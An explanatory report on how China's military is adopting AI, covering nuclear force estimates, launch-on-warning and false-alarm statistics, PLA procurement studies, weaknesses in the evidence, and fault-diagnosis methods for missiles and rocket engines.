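# AI and Autonomy in China's Conventional and Nuclear Forces: Fault Diagnosis, Remote Sensing and Launch on Warning

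## China's nuclear forces and the terms of the debate

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, is adding artificial intelligence (AI) to equipment it already has. Chinese engineers and officers write about software that finds faults in missiles, trains crews, steers gliding warheads, analyses satellite images and helps recognise an incoming attack. Some of this equipment is purely conventional, but some belongs to the nuclear forces or could serve them, and a mistake there could do far more harm. Whether AI makes the nuclear balance more or less stable depends on what weapons China has, how it intends to use them, and what each kind of software does.

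### The arsenal

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. The fullest public estimate comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group whose researchers draw on government statements, parade footage, commercial satellite images and private conversations with officials. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 620 warheads, divided roughly as follows.

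| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 475 | 409 |
| Land-based intermediate-range missiles (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 72, on six submarines | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads made for launchers still entering service | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

The Rocket Force, a branch of the PLA, operates China's ground-launched conventional and nuclear missiles. Some ride on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide in tunnels. Others sit in silos, and this part of the force has changed most. Since 2020 China has been building 320 new silos in three desert fields in the north and 30 more in mountains further south. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) believes that more than 100 of the desert silos now hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and saw no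 widespread loading, though crews may have loaded missiles unobserved. The disagreement affects estimates of China's total warheads, because the researchers can reproduce the Pentagon's figure, in the low 600s, only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

A silo that holds a missile may also be unable to launch it. In early 2024, US intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at one of the fields, probably to shelter repair work.

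The DF-26 missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometres and can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Probably only about a third of its launchers have a nuclear mission. An enemy who watches a crew prepare a missile may not know which warhead it carries, and could mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one. China's submarines are noisy by American and Russian standards, and their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the submarines have their main base. The bomber force is smaller still, with one publicly known nuclear unit.

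Nearly all the warheads are stored away from the missiles that would carry them. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China may have up to 34 warheads on operational missiles. The evidence for that figure is soft, consisting partly of private remarks by US officials about submarine patrols and partly of Pentagon reports of exercises by mobile missile units. President Xi Jinping's purge of the Rocket Force's leadership for corruption is another reason to doubt it, since a leader who distrusts his generals is unlikely to give them warheads in peacetime. The chapter also gives a total of 620 warheads, but the match adds little confidence because two of the same researchers produced both counts.

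By comparison, the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,400, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). The 1,000 figure is a Pentagon projection. To grow from 620 warheads to 1,000 in four years, China would have to add about 95 a year, and SIPRI's figures suggest that it added about 20 in 2025. Earlier American forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon eventually reported a number in the low 200s for 2020. However, China's new silos give it room for a much larger force, which it lacked when those forecasts were made.

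### No first use and the second strike

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, "at any time and under any circumstances". The government repeated this no-first-use pledge in white papers in May and November 2025 (Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). It also says that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires, but has never said how large that minimum is.

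Outsiders disagree about how firmly China would keep its no-first-use pledge in a war. Chinese officials have said in private that China might use nuclear weapons if its nuclear forces came under conventional attack, and the Pentagon thinks Beijing would consider using them first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's rule. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has moved away from the policy.

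A country that keeps such a promise must be able to retaliate with the nuclear forces that survive an attack, which strategists call a second strike. Some missiles must survive, and the leaders must know what has happened and be able to reach the launch units. The missiles must then work, and their warheads must get past the enemy's defences. AI could help or harm at any of these points. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, describes China's strategy as one of "assured retaliation".

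Kristensen and colleagues argue that this does not require missiles on constant alert. They reason that a nuclear attack would most likely follow weeks of tension or a conventional war, which would leave time to fit the warheads, and that even a large nuclear power could not destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains. The weak point of the argument is that the surviving missiles may be too few. A Chinese planner also has to consider how many of them would penetrate American missile defences, and whether the United States might one day find the hidden launchers.

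The order to retaliate would come from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which commands the PLA. It would probably go straight to the launch units rather than through the regional commands. In peacetime the forces keep what the government calls a moderate level of alert. Analysts have described six steps leading to a launch: everyday readiness, three rising classes of preparation, a preparatory order that sets the timing, and the formal order to fire. Each step gives people a chance to discover that an alarm was wrong. The Pentagon believes that China is shortening this process by moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire after its sensors indicate an attack and before the first warhead explodes.

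### Intelligentization, automation, autonomy and machine learning

Intelligentization is the PLA's word for building AI into weapons, command and training, and the last of three stages in the official plan for modernising the armed forces. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, describes the first stage, mechanization, as acquiring basic weapons that can deliver firepower. The second, informatization, meant connecting those weapons through computers and digital networks. In late 2020 the leadership added intelligentization to its guidelines and declared mechanization "basically accomplished". Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, a newsletter article on the new wording, adds that the stages overlap and that the PLA does not intend to wait for complete informatization before it takes up AI.

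Analysts at RAND (2026), an American research organisation, call intelligentization one of Xi's top priorities and link it to the aim of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. They relied on PLA publications and statements, which are good evidence of what the PLA wants but much weaker evidence of what its units have.

The word is used for very different machines. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) distinguish three ideas that are often confused, though they acknowledge that specialists still disagree about the boundaries between them.

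Automation means a machine follows fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An example is a computer that passes a launch order down a prearranged chain to missile units. Both superpowers were building systems for such tasks during the Cold War.

Autonomy is the ability to perform a task without human input while responding to the surroundings. A drone that loses its radio link and finds its own way around an air-defence battery is acting autonomously. Armed forces want autonomy for tasks that are too fast for people or too far away for a reliable signal.

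In machine learning, engineers give a program a large number of examples, and it extracts statistical patterns from them instead of following hand-written rules. Given enough labelled satellite images, such a program can mark probable missile launchers in a new one. It can also fail in ways that no human analyst would. Researchers have made image-recognition software mislabel images completely by changing them too slightly for people to notice. Designers often cannot trace how a program reached its answer.

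A system can have one of these properties without the others. Engineers built autonomous weapons with handwritten rules long before recent advances in machine learning, and a program that marks launchers for an analyst to check has very little autonomy. Knowing that a nuclear force "uses AI" therefore tells us almost nothing about the danger. It is more useful to know what the program's output triggers and whether anyone checks it first.

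### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

A program that sorts signals into threats and non-threats can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alarm when there is no threat, such as a report of a missile attack that is not happening. A false negative is a missed threat, such as a real attack that the sensors fail to report. Engineers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. If they require stronger evidence before the program raises an alarm, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real threats.

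On 26 September 1983, a satellite error caused the Soviet warning system to report five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, checked the other intelligence he had, but it was inconclusive. He reported a false alarm because he knew the system had flaws and didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

Petrov weighed the alarm against how unlikely such an attack was to begin with. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, is a way to do this with numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning system makes a million checks and that a real attack is under way in 100 of them, or one in 10,000. Suppose also that the system is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is an attack.

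- In the 100 checks with a real attack, it raises 99 alarms and misses one.
- In the other 999,900 checks, it is wrong 1 per cent of the time and raises 9,999 false alarms.

That makes 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. The chance that any given alarm means an attack is 99 divided by 10,098, or just under 1 per cent. Written as Bayes' rule:

P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

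So about 99 alarms in 100 are false, although the detector is right 99 times in 100. Checks with no attack under way outnumber real attacks so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones. Making the system better at spotting real attacks hardly helps. If it caught all 100, still only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent helps much more, raising that share to about 9 per cent. When the system raises no alarm, it is wrong only about once in 990,000 checks.

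The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If a crisis made an attack 100 times more likely, so that one occurred in every 100 checks, the same detector would produce 9,900 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. Officers would have good reason to take an alarm more seriously than in peacetime, but half of the alarms would still be false. Real warning crews have more information than a single yes or no, including the number of missiles and where they came from, so these figures are not estimates for any actual system.

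### Strategic stability and two questions

Strategic stability is a state of affairs in which each side is confident that its nuclear deterrent cannot be undermined. Boulanin and colleagues connect it to two incentives that should be absent: to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, and to build more of them in peacetime. For China's forces, the effect of any particular use of AI comes down to two questions:

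- Does it make Chinese retaliation more assured?
- Does it make a launch by mistake more likely?

"Mistake" here can mean a machine failure, an unauthorized launch, or an unintended escalation from conventional to nuclear war. A government might escalate this way if, for instance, it misread an attack on a radar station as the start of a nuclear strike.

Sometimes one improvement gives a good answer to both questions. Leaders who trust their missiles to survive have less reason to fire in a hurry, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make China's leadership less prone to overreact for this reason. In other cases the answers differ. A program might sort radar and satellite data faster than people can, giving the leadership extra minutes to disperse launchers or make a decision, so that more of the force survives. But the danger of a false positive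 from that program depends on how much time and checking stand between its output and the missiles. If the warheads are in storage, a false positive sets off a scramble, and people have time to find the error. If the missiles are armed and ready to go within minutes, it could end in a launch.

Who owns the technology also matters. In a 2018 study summarised by Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that better reconnaissance can give distrustful rivals more credible information about each other's actions. But the United States could also use it to track China's mobile launchers. In their view, finding only some of the launchers could do harm by making China's ability to retaliate less credible. A state in that position might feel pressure to strike early or to rush unsafe AI systems into service.

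Boulanin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at the balance of power. AI can narrow or widen an imbalance between two states, depending on which side it strengthens. A government that expects its rival to develop such AI may build more weapons or raise its alert level before the rival succeeds. However, they doubt that AI alone would set off a nuclear war, and they give at least as much weight to political tension and poor communication.

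Chinese writers disagree about warning systems too. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, worries that leaders in an emergency would not know whether to believe a system whose workings they cannot inspect. Both could be right, since a system might be more accurate on average and still leave its users unable to tell whether a particular warning is correct.

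It is hard to establish how much of this is already in service. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many of the world's nuclear command, control and communications systems (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures that give nuclear forces their warnings and orders. They assume that it mainly supports maintenance, training and routine monitoring and plays little part in targeting or launch decisions. For China that remains an assumption, and outsiders have to test it largely from what Chinese engineers publish and what the PLA buys.

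## What Chinese technical papers and contracts show

Researchers outside China have reviewed thousands of Chinese technical papers and PLA purchasing notices. They have learned a good deal about drones, sensors and maintenance software, but much less about nuclear weapons.

### Papers about equipment that already exists

Saalman's April 2018 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Fear of False Negatives*, described a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings by authors at universities, military academies and state companies across the defence sector. These institutions included an academy for armoured forces, a naval aviation institute in Qingdao, the National Defense University, a fibre-optics laboratory and the tactical weapons division of an academy that designs rockets.

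Saalman found a "relatively conservative" set of uses. Most of the research was a methodical study of ways to improve existing weapons and vehicles. She rarely saw the word "singularity", meaning a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow, in Chinese writing on actual military developments. When she did, it usually referred to American ideas. Western accounts of Chinese thinking had given a coming battlefield singularity much more attention.

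This result partly reflects who wrote the papers. An engineer at an institute for armoured vehicles will usually write about armoured vehicles, while officers with theories about future war often publish in newspapers and strategy journals. The review is therefore better evidence of what engineers were working on than of what the leadership wanted. It is also more than eight years old and predates the large language models (text-generating programs such as ChatGPT) that the PLA now wants to buy. One of its findings still comes up in debates about missile warning. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the Chinese authors, unlike American military analysts, concentrated on preventing false negatives.

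### What the PLA bought in 2020

A purchase is stronger evidence than a paper, because someone thought the equipment worth paying for. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied PLA purchasing in several reports. The first large one, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), covers purchasing notices from 30 March to 1 December 2020.

Of the 66,207 notices the researchers began with, about 21,000 announced that a supplier had won an equipment contract. Of those, 18,354 were public, for everything from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms, including "autonomous", "intelligent" and "learning", and got 523 matches. They discarded 180 that had nothing to do with AI, such as military education contracts that matched "learning". They sorted the remaining 343, or 1.9 per cent of the public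 contracts, by use. The last row of the table is the remainder.

| Use | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
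| Other | 41 | 12% |

These figures only partly support Saalman's picture of AI as an improvement to old equipment. Reconnaissance, maintenance and training made up just over a third of the contracts, but so did drones and other vehicles, many of them new. It is uncertain how much AI the vehicles contained, because Chinese engineers often use the words for "unmanned" and "autonomous" loosely, and some of these contracts may have been for ordinary remote-controlled aircraft. CSET acknowledges that the nature of the "intelligence" is unclear in most of the contracts, the cheapest of which was $1,300 for an "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm.

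Command and control, the area most relevant to the danger of a mistaken launch, accounted for only 15 contracts. Most had vague names such as "smart management systems". The few with enough detail to judge seemed to help people make decisions, and the researchers saw no sign that they would replace human decision-makers. The researchers thought the most important command projects were probably classified.

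The contracts were small, averaging about $240,000 among the 205 that gave a price, with the largest at $3 million. Yet CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure matches 1.9 per cent of an equipment budget of about $86 billion, so it seems to assume that AI's share of equipment spending equals its share of the number of public contracts. This assumption is weak because a contract for ball bearings counts as much as one for a drone. At the average price, all 343 contracts would total about $82 million over the eight months, and the rest of the estimate is spending that nobody outside China has seen.

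### What it asked for in 2023 and 2024

CSET's more recent study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined a larger sample of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. These requests are weaker evidence because in each one a unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid, and it may never receive a usable offer.

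The researchers found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese. Their report covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most requests for vehicles, satellites and training to later studies. Three themes stand out:

- **Decision support.** The PLA wants software that gathers news, maps and intelligence, forecasts events and helps commanders plan. It values such software partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses among its officers.
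- **Combining sensor data.** Many requests were for programs that merge data from satellites, drones, sonar and other sensors to find and follow targets, above all American ships and submarines.
- **Information and surveillance.** Units asked for tools to make and detect deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), to guard bases and to monitor phones.

The forecasting software could matter in a nuclear crisis even if it is not connected to a missile. Probasco and colleagues warn that growing reliance on AI to interpret world events could complicate how governments signal their intentions and control escalation. A commander whose software has just predicted an attack may also be more likely to believe an alarm. It is not known whether any Chinese nuclear commander receives such forecasts.

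The 26-fold difference between the 343 contracts and the 9,000 requests does not measure growth in the PLA's demand for AI. The earlier study counted contracts awarded over eight months, while the later one counted requests made over two years and used a broader definition of "AI-related" that includes virtual reality, data storage and smart manufacturing. The later study's researchers also included requests when in doubt, so some of the "algorithms" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics.

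For the same reason, the researchers did not count requests by technique or military task. Many notices were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks, so totals would have looked more exact than they were. This was sensible, but it means nobody can use the study to tell whether the PLA wants, for example, submarine detection more than cyber defence. The findings are also hard to check. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers withhold references to individual documents because they are sensitive, although they invite questions about them. By contrast, CSET published its raw data for the 2020 contracts.

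Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and expects many of the projects to fail. They did not investigate which projects units later adopted.

### Why a request may not become a working system

Chinese specialists have described some of the difficulties themselves. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 articles on military AI published in Chinese journals between 2020 and 2022, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 gave no affiliation or came from elsewhere.

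Many authors thought the PLA was behind the US military. They wrote that it had trouble collecting and managing military data, lacked high-end sensors, and needed more rigorous standards and testing. They also warned that its networks might not survive hacking and jamming in a major war. Several authors worried that AI that nobody could fully trust might kill civilians, fire on friendly forces, or start or escalate a war.

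The PLA is short of data because China has little recent combat experience. CSET notes that the PLA has struggled to obtain some of the data it needs to train target-recognition software, such as the radar signatures of foreign equipment. Spending more on computers would not supply this data.

Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick had to infer weaknesses indirectly. When an author recommended that China develop a technology, Bresnick took this as a sign that China lacked it or had too little of it. That is often a fair inference, though engineers also recommend improvements to things that already work. Some authors probably did not know what classified programmes had achieved, and censors may have kept the bluntest articles out of print. The articles also stop at the end of 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI. Still, authors from the PLA, industry and universities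 had little reason to invent weaknesses when writing for Chinese colleagues.

### A ladder of evidence

Several stages separate a published idea from equipment that soldiers use every day, and much confusion about Chinese military AI comes from treating them as one. The list below runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest, with examples from CSET and Saalman's 2026 study of AI in nuclear forces.

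| Rung | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Someone has studied the idea | Researchers published work on using deep learning to simulate debris from very fast collisions |
| Prototype | A version works in a test | In 2020 the Sea-Whale 2000, a robot submarine, completed a 37-day test in the South China Sea |
| Contract | Someone has agreed to pay for it | In 2020 the Ground Force ordered decision-making software for battalion and company commanders |
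| Exercise | Military personnel have practised with it | In 2021 Chinese media reported that an AI system had beaten a top pilot in a simulated dogfight |
| Fielded system | Units use it in their normal work | The PLA reportedly uses DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for non-combat support |

The order is approximate. A contract often pays for a prototype, and a secret system may be in service without leaving evidence at any lower level. A request for proposals ranks just below a contract because no supplier has yet agreed to deliver anything. The quality of the reporting also matters. The dogfight took place in a simulator and the account came from Chinese media, so it is weaker evidence than an exercise that outsiders observed.

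Saalman lists the debris simulation among the AI research of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads. The paper shows only that someone applied a common technique to a physics problem that also has civilian uses, such as protecting spacecraft. It does not show that China designs warheads with AI, though the academy's nuclear role could easily lead a reader to think so.

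People also tend to treat evidence about a weapon as evidence about the AI it is said to contain. China's DF-26 missile is certainly in service, but the claim that it contains AI needs separate evidence.

### SIPRI's map of AI in nuclear systems

Saalman's study, which SIPRI published in February 2026, is the broadest recent attempt to find that evidence. She surveyed nuclear and nuclear-related systems in China, India and the United States, and grouped them by what AI might do in each: guide a missile, help a crew make decisions, run simulations, analyse images or control a drone. Because governments publish little about this, she relied heavily on technical papers, company material and press reports. These sources let her treat three very different countries in roughly the same way.

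She chose the systems with the strongest potential for AI, so a system can appear on her map without any sign that it uses AI. The chapter on China usually makes this clear, but the opening summary often does not.

In the summary, Saalman writes that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability in the DF-26, and decision-making and situational awareness in two bombers, the H-6N and the H-20. Because the DF-26 appears in a list of AI applications, most readers will conclude that it uses AI, though she says only that it has precise guidance, which engineers can achieve without AI. In the chapter itself, she writes only that AI "has the potential" to improve the guidance of China's missiles, that pattern recognition "would" help the DF-26 hit moving ships, and that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". She cites a general reference page about the missile for the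 DF-26 and a magazine article about the bomber for the H-20.

The claim that the DF-26 and the bombers use AI does not reach even the first rung of the ladder, because it is an outsider's inference from what the weapons have to do. The inference may be right, since the PLA has good reason to want better guidance, but the study does not prove it.

Much of the chapter's evidence about contracts comes from CSET's list of purchases in 2020. When the two studies agree about drones or satellite software, they are often describing the same contract, so the later study adds no independent confirmation. Claims can also become more definite when one report repeats another. CSET recorded an Air Force contract for "intelligent self-flying machinery" and warned that "intelligent" might mean many things, but Saalman calls the machinery "AI-enabled".

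The map is more useful for showing where evidence is missing. Saalman reports that Chinese discussions of AI do not cover the missiles on the country's submarines. She also found that much of the open Chinese writing on nuclear uses of AI and simulation is about civil power stations. It covers maintenance, monitoring and safety, which a missile force also needs, but no document she cites shows the missile force adopting methods from power stations.

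### Careers, borrowed ideas and headlines

Researchers in China, as elsewhere, need publications to advance their careers. A paper in which a new algorithm beats an old one in simulation counts toward this whether or not any military unit uses the algorithm. This encourages researchers to publish many small technical improvements and to present them as militarily important. A large number of papers on a subject may therefore reflect how easy it is to publish on, for instance because data are available, more than how urgent the PLA considers it.

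Many Chinese papers are also about other countries' weapons. Saalman points out that American systems feature prominently in work from many Chinese universities, companies and military institutes. Some researchers want to copy these systems and others want to defeat them. CSET, for example, found several lines of Chinese research on jamming two American drone-swarm projects. A careless reader, or one relying on a keyword search, can mistake a Chinese description of an American plan for a Chinese plan. The risk is greatest with alarming ideas, because a Chinese author can discuss an American programme far more freely than a Chinese one.

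Foreign reporting adds its own errors, which usually make China look more advanced or more threatening. In its 2021 summary, CSET wrote of "extraordinary progress" in procuring AI for "combat and support functions". The Record's headline, *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*, left out the support functions, although maintenance, logistics and training made up a good part of the contracts. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US artificial intelligence* reported that only 22 of the PLA's 273 known AI suppliers were free of American trade restrictions, when CSET had found that only 22 were subject to them.

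The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, made a more serious mistake when it cited Saalman's SIPRI study as documenting China's use of AI to manage warships and evaluate threat patterns. The study's passages on both subjects are about India.

### What secrecy hides

About a quarter of the notices that CSET collected were classified as confidential or secret, so the researchers could learn little about them. Units classified more than half of the notices that set out requirements, meaning technologies they needed but did not have. As a result, the public record is least complete on what the PLA considers its gaps.

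The public notices are also unrepresentative of the rest. China's leaders want the armed forces to draw on civilian technology companies, a policy called military-civil fusion, which CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines in more detail. Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA publishes requests partly to reach firms that have never worked for it. Such firms can offer image recognition, translation software or small drones, but they are much less likely to build a nuclear missile's guidance system, and a unit that needs one has no reason to advertise. This alone would make the PLA's use of AI look more commercial and less nuclear than it is.

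The Rocket Force awarded only four of the 343 contracts in 2020. The Ground Force awarded 58, the Navy 51, and the Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, 65. The Rocket Force may have bought little AI, or it may have kept its purchases secret. The Air Force awarded only ten, so a low number is not unique to the nuclear missile force. Some of the relevant work may also fall under the 82 contracts awarded by the largest buyer, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. It builds both space rockets and ballistic missiles, and a notice for diagnostic software or sensors may not specify which of them the equipment is for.

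Nuclear command is even harder to observe from outside. The Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, an earlier survey of new technology in China's NC3, offers only "initial indicators" of what the PLA was starting to explore or might later adopt in early warning, decision support, targeting and secure communications. Some of these technologies could make China's leaders more confident that they would be able to retaliate, while others could increase the danger of miscalculation if the PLA introduced them without enough testing. Public contracts cannot settle which is happening, because purchases for nuclear command are among the least likely to appear in them. Finding no such purchase is therefore very weak evidence that none took place.

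## Fault diagnosis in missiles, rocket engines and aircraft

Fault diagnosis means using sensor data to detect that equipment is failing and to identify which part is failing and why. It allows predictive maintenance, in which crews replace a part shortly before it is likely to break instead of on a fixed date or after a breakdown. CSET's list of 2020 contracts includes predictive maintenance, and engineers at the Rocket Force's own university publish on the subject. Their papers explain the methods in detail but do not show what runs on an operational missile.

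### How a machine finds a fault

A cruise missile carries air-data sensors, which measure its airspeed and the angles at which air flows past it. If a leaking probe feeds a wrong airspeed to the guidance system, the missile may crash. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *A Fault Diagnosis Method for a Missile Air Data System*, describe software that looks for such faults. Software for an engine or a drone follows much the same steps:

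1. Sensors record quantities such as pressure, temperature and speed, often hundreds of times a second.
2. A model of normal behaviour predicts what each sensor should read. In the missile, the equations of motion and the readings of its gyroscopes and accelerometers give an expected airspeed.
3. The software subtracts the predicted value from the measured one. The difference is the residual. If the missile should be flying at 240 metres per second and the sensor reads 252, the residual is 12.
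4. The software compares the residual with a threshold. Healthy sensors also produce small residuals, because of noise, so only a large one raises an alarm.
5. The pattern of residuals points to the failing part. If the airspeed is wrong and both angles are right, the airspeed sensor is the likely cause.
6. For a part that is wearing out, the software forecasts how long it will last.

Software often combines several residuals into one score. If the sensors' errors are independent, a common choice is

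s = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + (r₃/σ₃)²

where each r is a residual and each σ is that sensor's normal scatter (its standard deviation). With three sensors, a threshold of 11.3 gives a false alarm in about 1 per cent of checks. If all three sensors are off by twice their normal scatter, s is 12 and the software raises an alarm, although none of the three readings would stand out alone.

A fault that grows slowly can stay under the threshold because the program that predicts the airspeed keeps correcting itself with new measurements. Its predictions drift along with the failing sensor, so the residual stays small. Wang and colleagues therefore also recorded how much the program corrected itself at each step, and trained a neural network on both the residuals and the corrections.

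Another remedy is a cumulative sum, which *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) applies to the valves of a European space launcher's engine to reduce false alarms. The software subtracts a small allowance from each residual, adds up the results, and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative. With an allowance of 1 and an alarm level of 4, a single freak reading of 3 adds 2 to the total and raises no alarm. A steady residual of 1.5 would never cross a simple threshold of 3, but it adds 0.5 each time and passes the alarm level at the ninth reading.

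The last step forecasts the remaining useful life, which *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) defines as the time until a system can no longer perform its functions. The simplest method extends a trend. If a gyroscope's error is 0.4 units and grows by 0.05 units a year, it will reach a limit of 0.7 in six years. But wear is irregular, and identical parts under similar conditions can last for very different times. If the yearly growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, the six-year forecast has a standard deviation of nearly two and a half years, and more than half of such gyroscopes fail before six years. *Remaining useful life prediction for mixed stochastic deteriorating equipment* (2023), from the Rocket Force University of Engineering and the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, uses a more complex random process in which each change depends partly on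 earlier ones.

### Rules, physics and learned patterns

The model of normal behaviour can come from specialists' rules, from physics or from data. In a rule-based system, specialists write down which symptoms point to which fault. Engineers built such systems for the Space Shuttle's main engine in the late 1980s. The reasoning in these systems is easy to check, but they find only faults that the specialists anticipated.

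A physical model, such as the missile's equations of motion, lets an engineer trace an alarm to a particular quantity. But a wrong equation produces a residual just as a failing part does, and nobody can describe a rocket engine exactly. *Application issues of data-driven intelligent fault diagnosis technologies for liquid rocket engines* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an "irreconcilable contradiction" between the accuracy of the diagnosis and the accuracy of the model. The review appeared in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, a leading Chinese aerospace journal, and its corresponding author works at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

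Learned methods work without exact equations or a complete set of rules, but they need many examples, and their reasoning is harder to check. Yang and colleagues identify three major obstacles to using these methods on real engines. The research they cite deals largely with scarce examples of faults, moving a program from one machine to another, and explaining the program's results.

### Where to set the threshold

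Whatever the method, somebody has to decide how large a residual justifies taking a missile out of service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force tests 1,000 missiles, 50 of which have a failing gyroscope, and withdraws every missile whose residual is above a chosen threshold. The residuals average 0 for healthy gyroscopes and 3 for failing ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

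| Threshold | Failing missiles withdrawn | Failing missiles missed | Healthy missiles withdrawn | Working missiles still in service | Working missiles after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 151 | 799 | 999 |
| 2 | 42 | 8 | 22 | 928 | 992 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 949 | 975 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 avoids 150 needless withdrawals but leaves 24 more faulty missiles in service. The lowest threshold gives the most working missiles if crews have time for repairs, but the fewest if war may start tomorrow, because 151 good missiles are in the workshop. A commander in a crisis therefore has a reason to raise the threshold and accept more hidden faults. But for a fault that could cause an explosion, a low threshold makes sense even in a crisis.

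Better measurements help more than any choice of threshold. If technicians average four independent readings, the standard deviation of the measurement error halves. With a threshold of 1.5, they would then withdraw about one healthy missile and almost never miss a failing one. But four readings from the same badly calibrated test bench are not independent, and averaging them would not remove the calibration error.

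### Learning from 82 engine failures

Liquid-fuel rocket engines work close to the limits of what is technically feasible, which makes them prone to faults. According to *Machine Learning Methods for the Design and Operation of Liquid Rocket Engines* (2021), from the German Aerospace Center, diagnosis may have to work in real time and during start-up, when the engine's normal state is changing.

*Temporal-Enhanced GAN-Based Few-Shot Fault Data Augmentation and Intelligent Diagnosis* (2026), by researchers at the Beijing Aerospace Propulsion Institute and the Beijing Institute of Technology, is unusual in using real engine failures. The researchers had 407 recordings from a test stand, of which 325 were normal and 82 were failures: 14 damaged ball bearings, 27 fractured turbine rotors, 8 burnt oxygen pumps and 33 broken pipes. Each recording contained 14 measurements, mostly pressures, over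 15 seconds.

Because 82 failures are too few to train a large neural network, the researchers added artificial ones in two steps. An unnamed partner institution supplied simulated runs, which raised the number of failures to 199. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces imitation recordings and a second scores how realistic they are. The imitations brought the total to 1,097 failures, of which only about one in 13 came from a real engine.

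The finished classifier correctly identified all 98 normal runs and all 24 failures in the real recordings that the researchers had held back for testing. However, a classifier that missed 12 per cent of failures would still catch all 24 about one time in 20. Only two of the test cases were burnt oxygen pumps, and a classifier that recognised half of such failures would get both right one time in four. The researchers urge caution for this reason.

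The recordings also run from 10 seconds before the engine's emergency shutdown to 5 seconds after it. The program therefore identified the cause of failures that had already stopped the engine. This would help a test crew, but it does not show that the program could warn in time to save an engine in flight.

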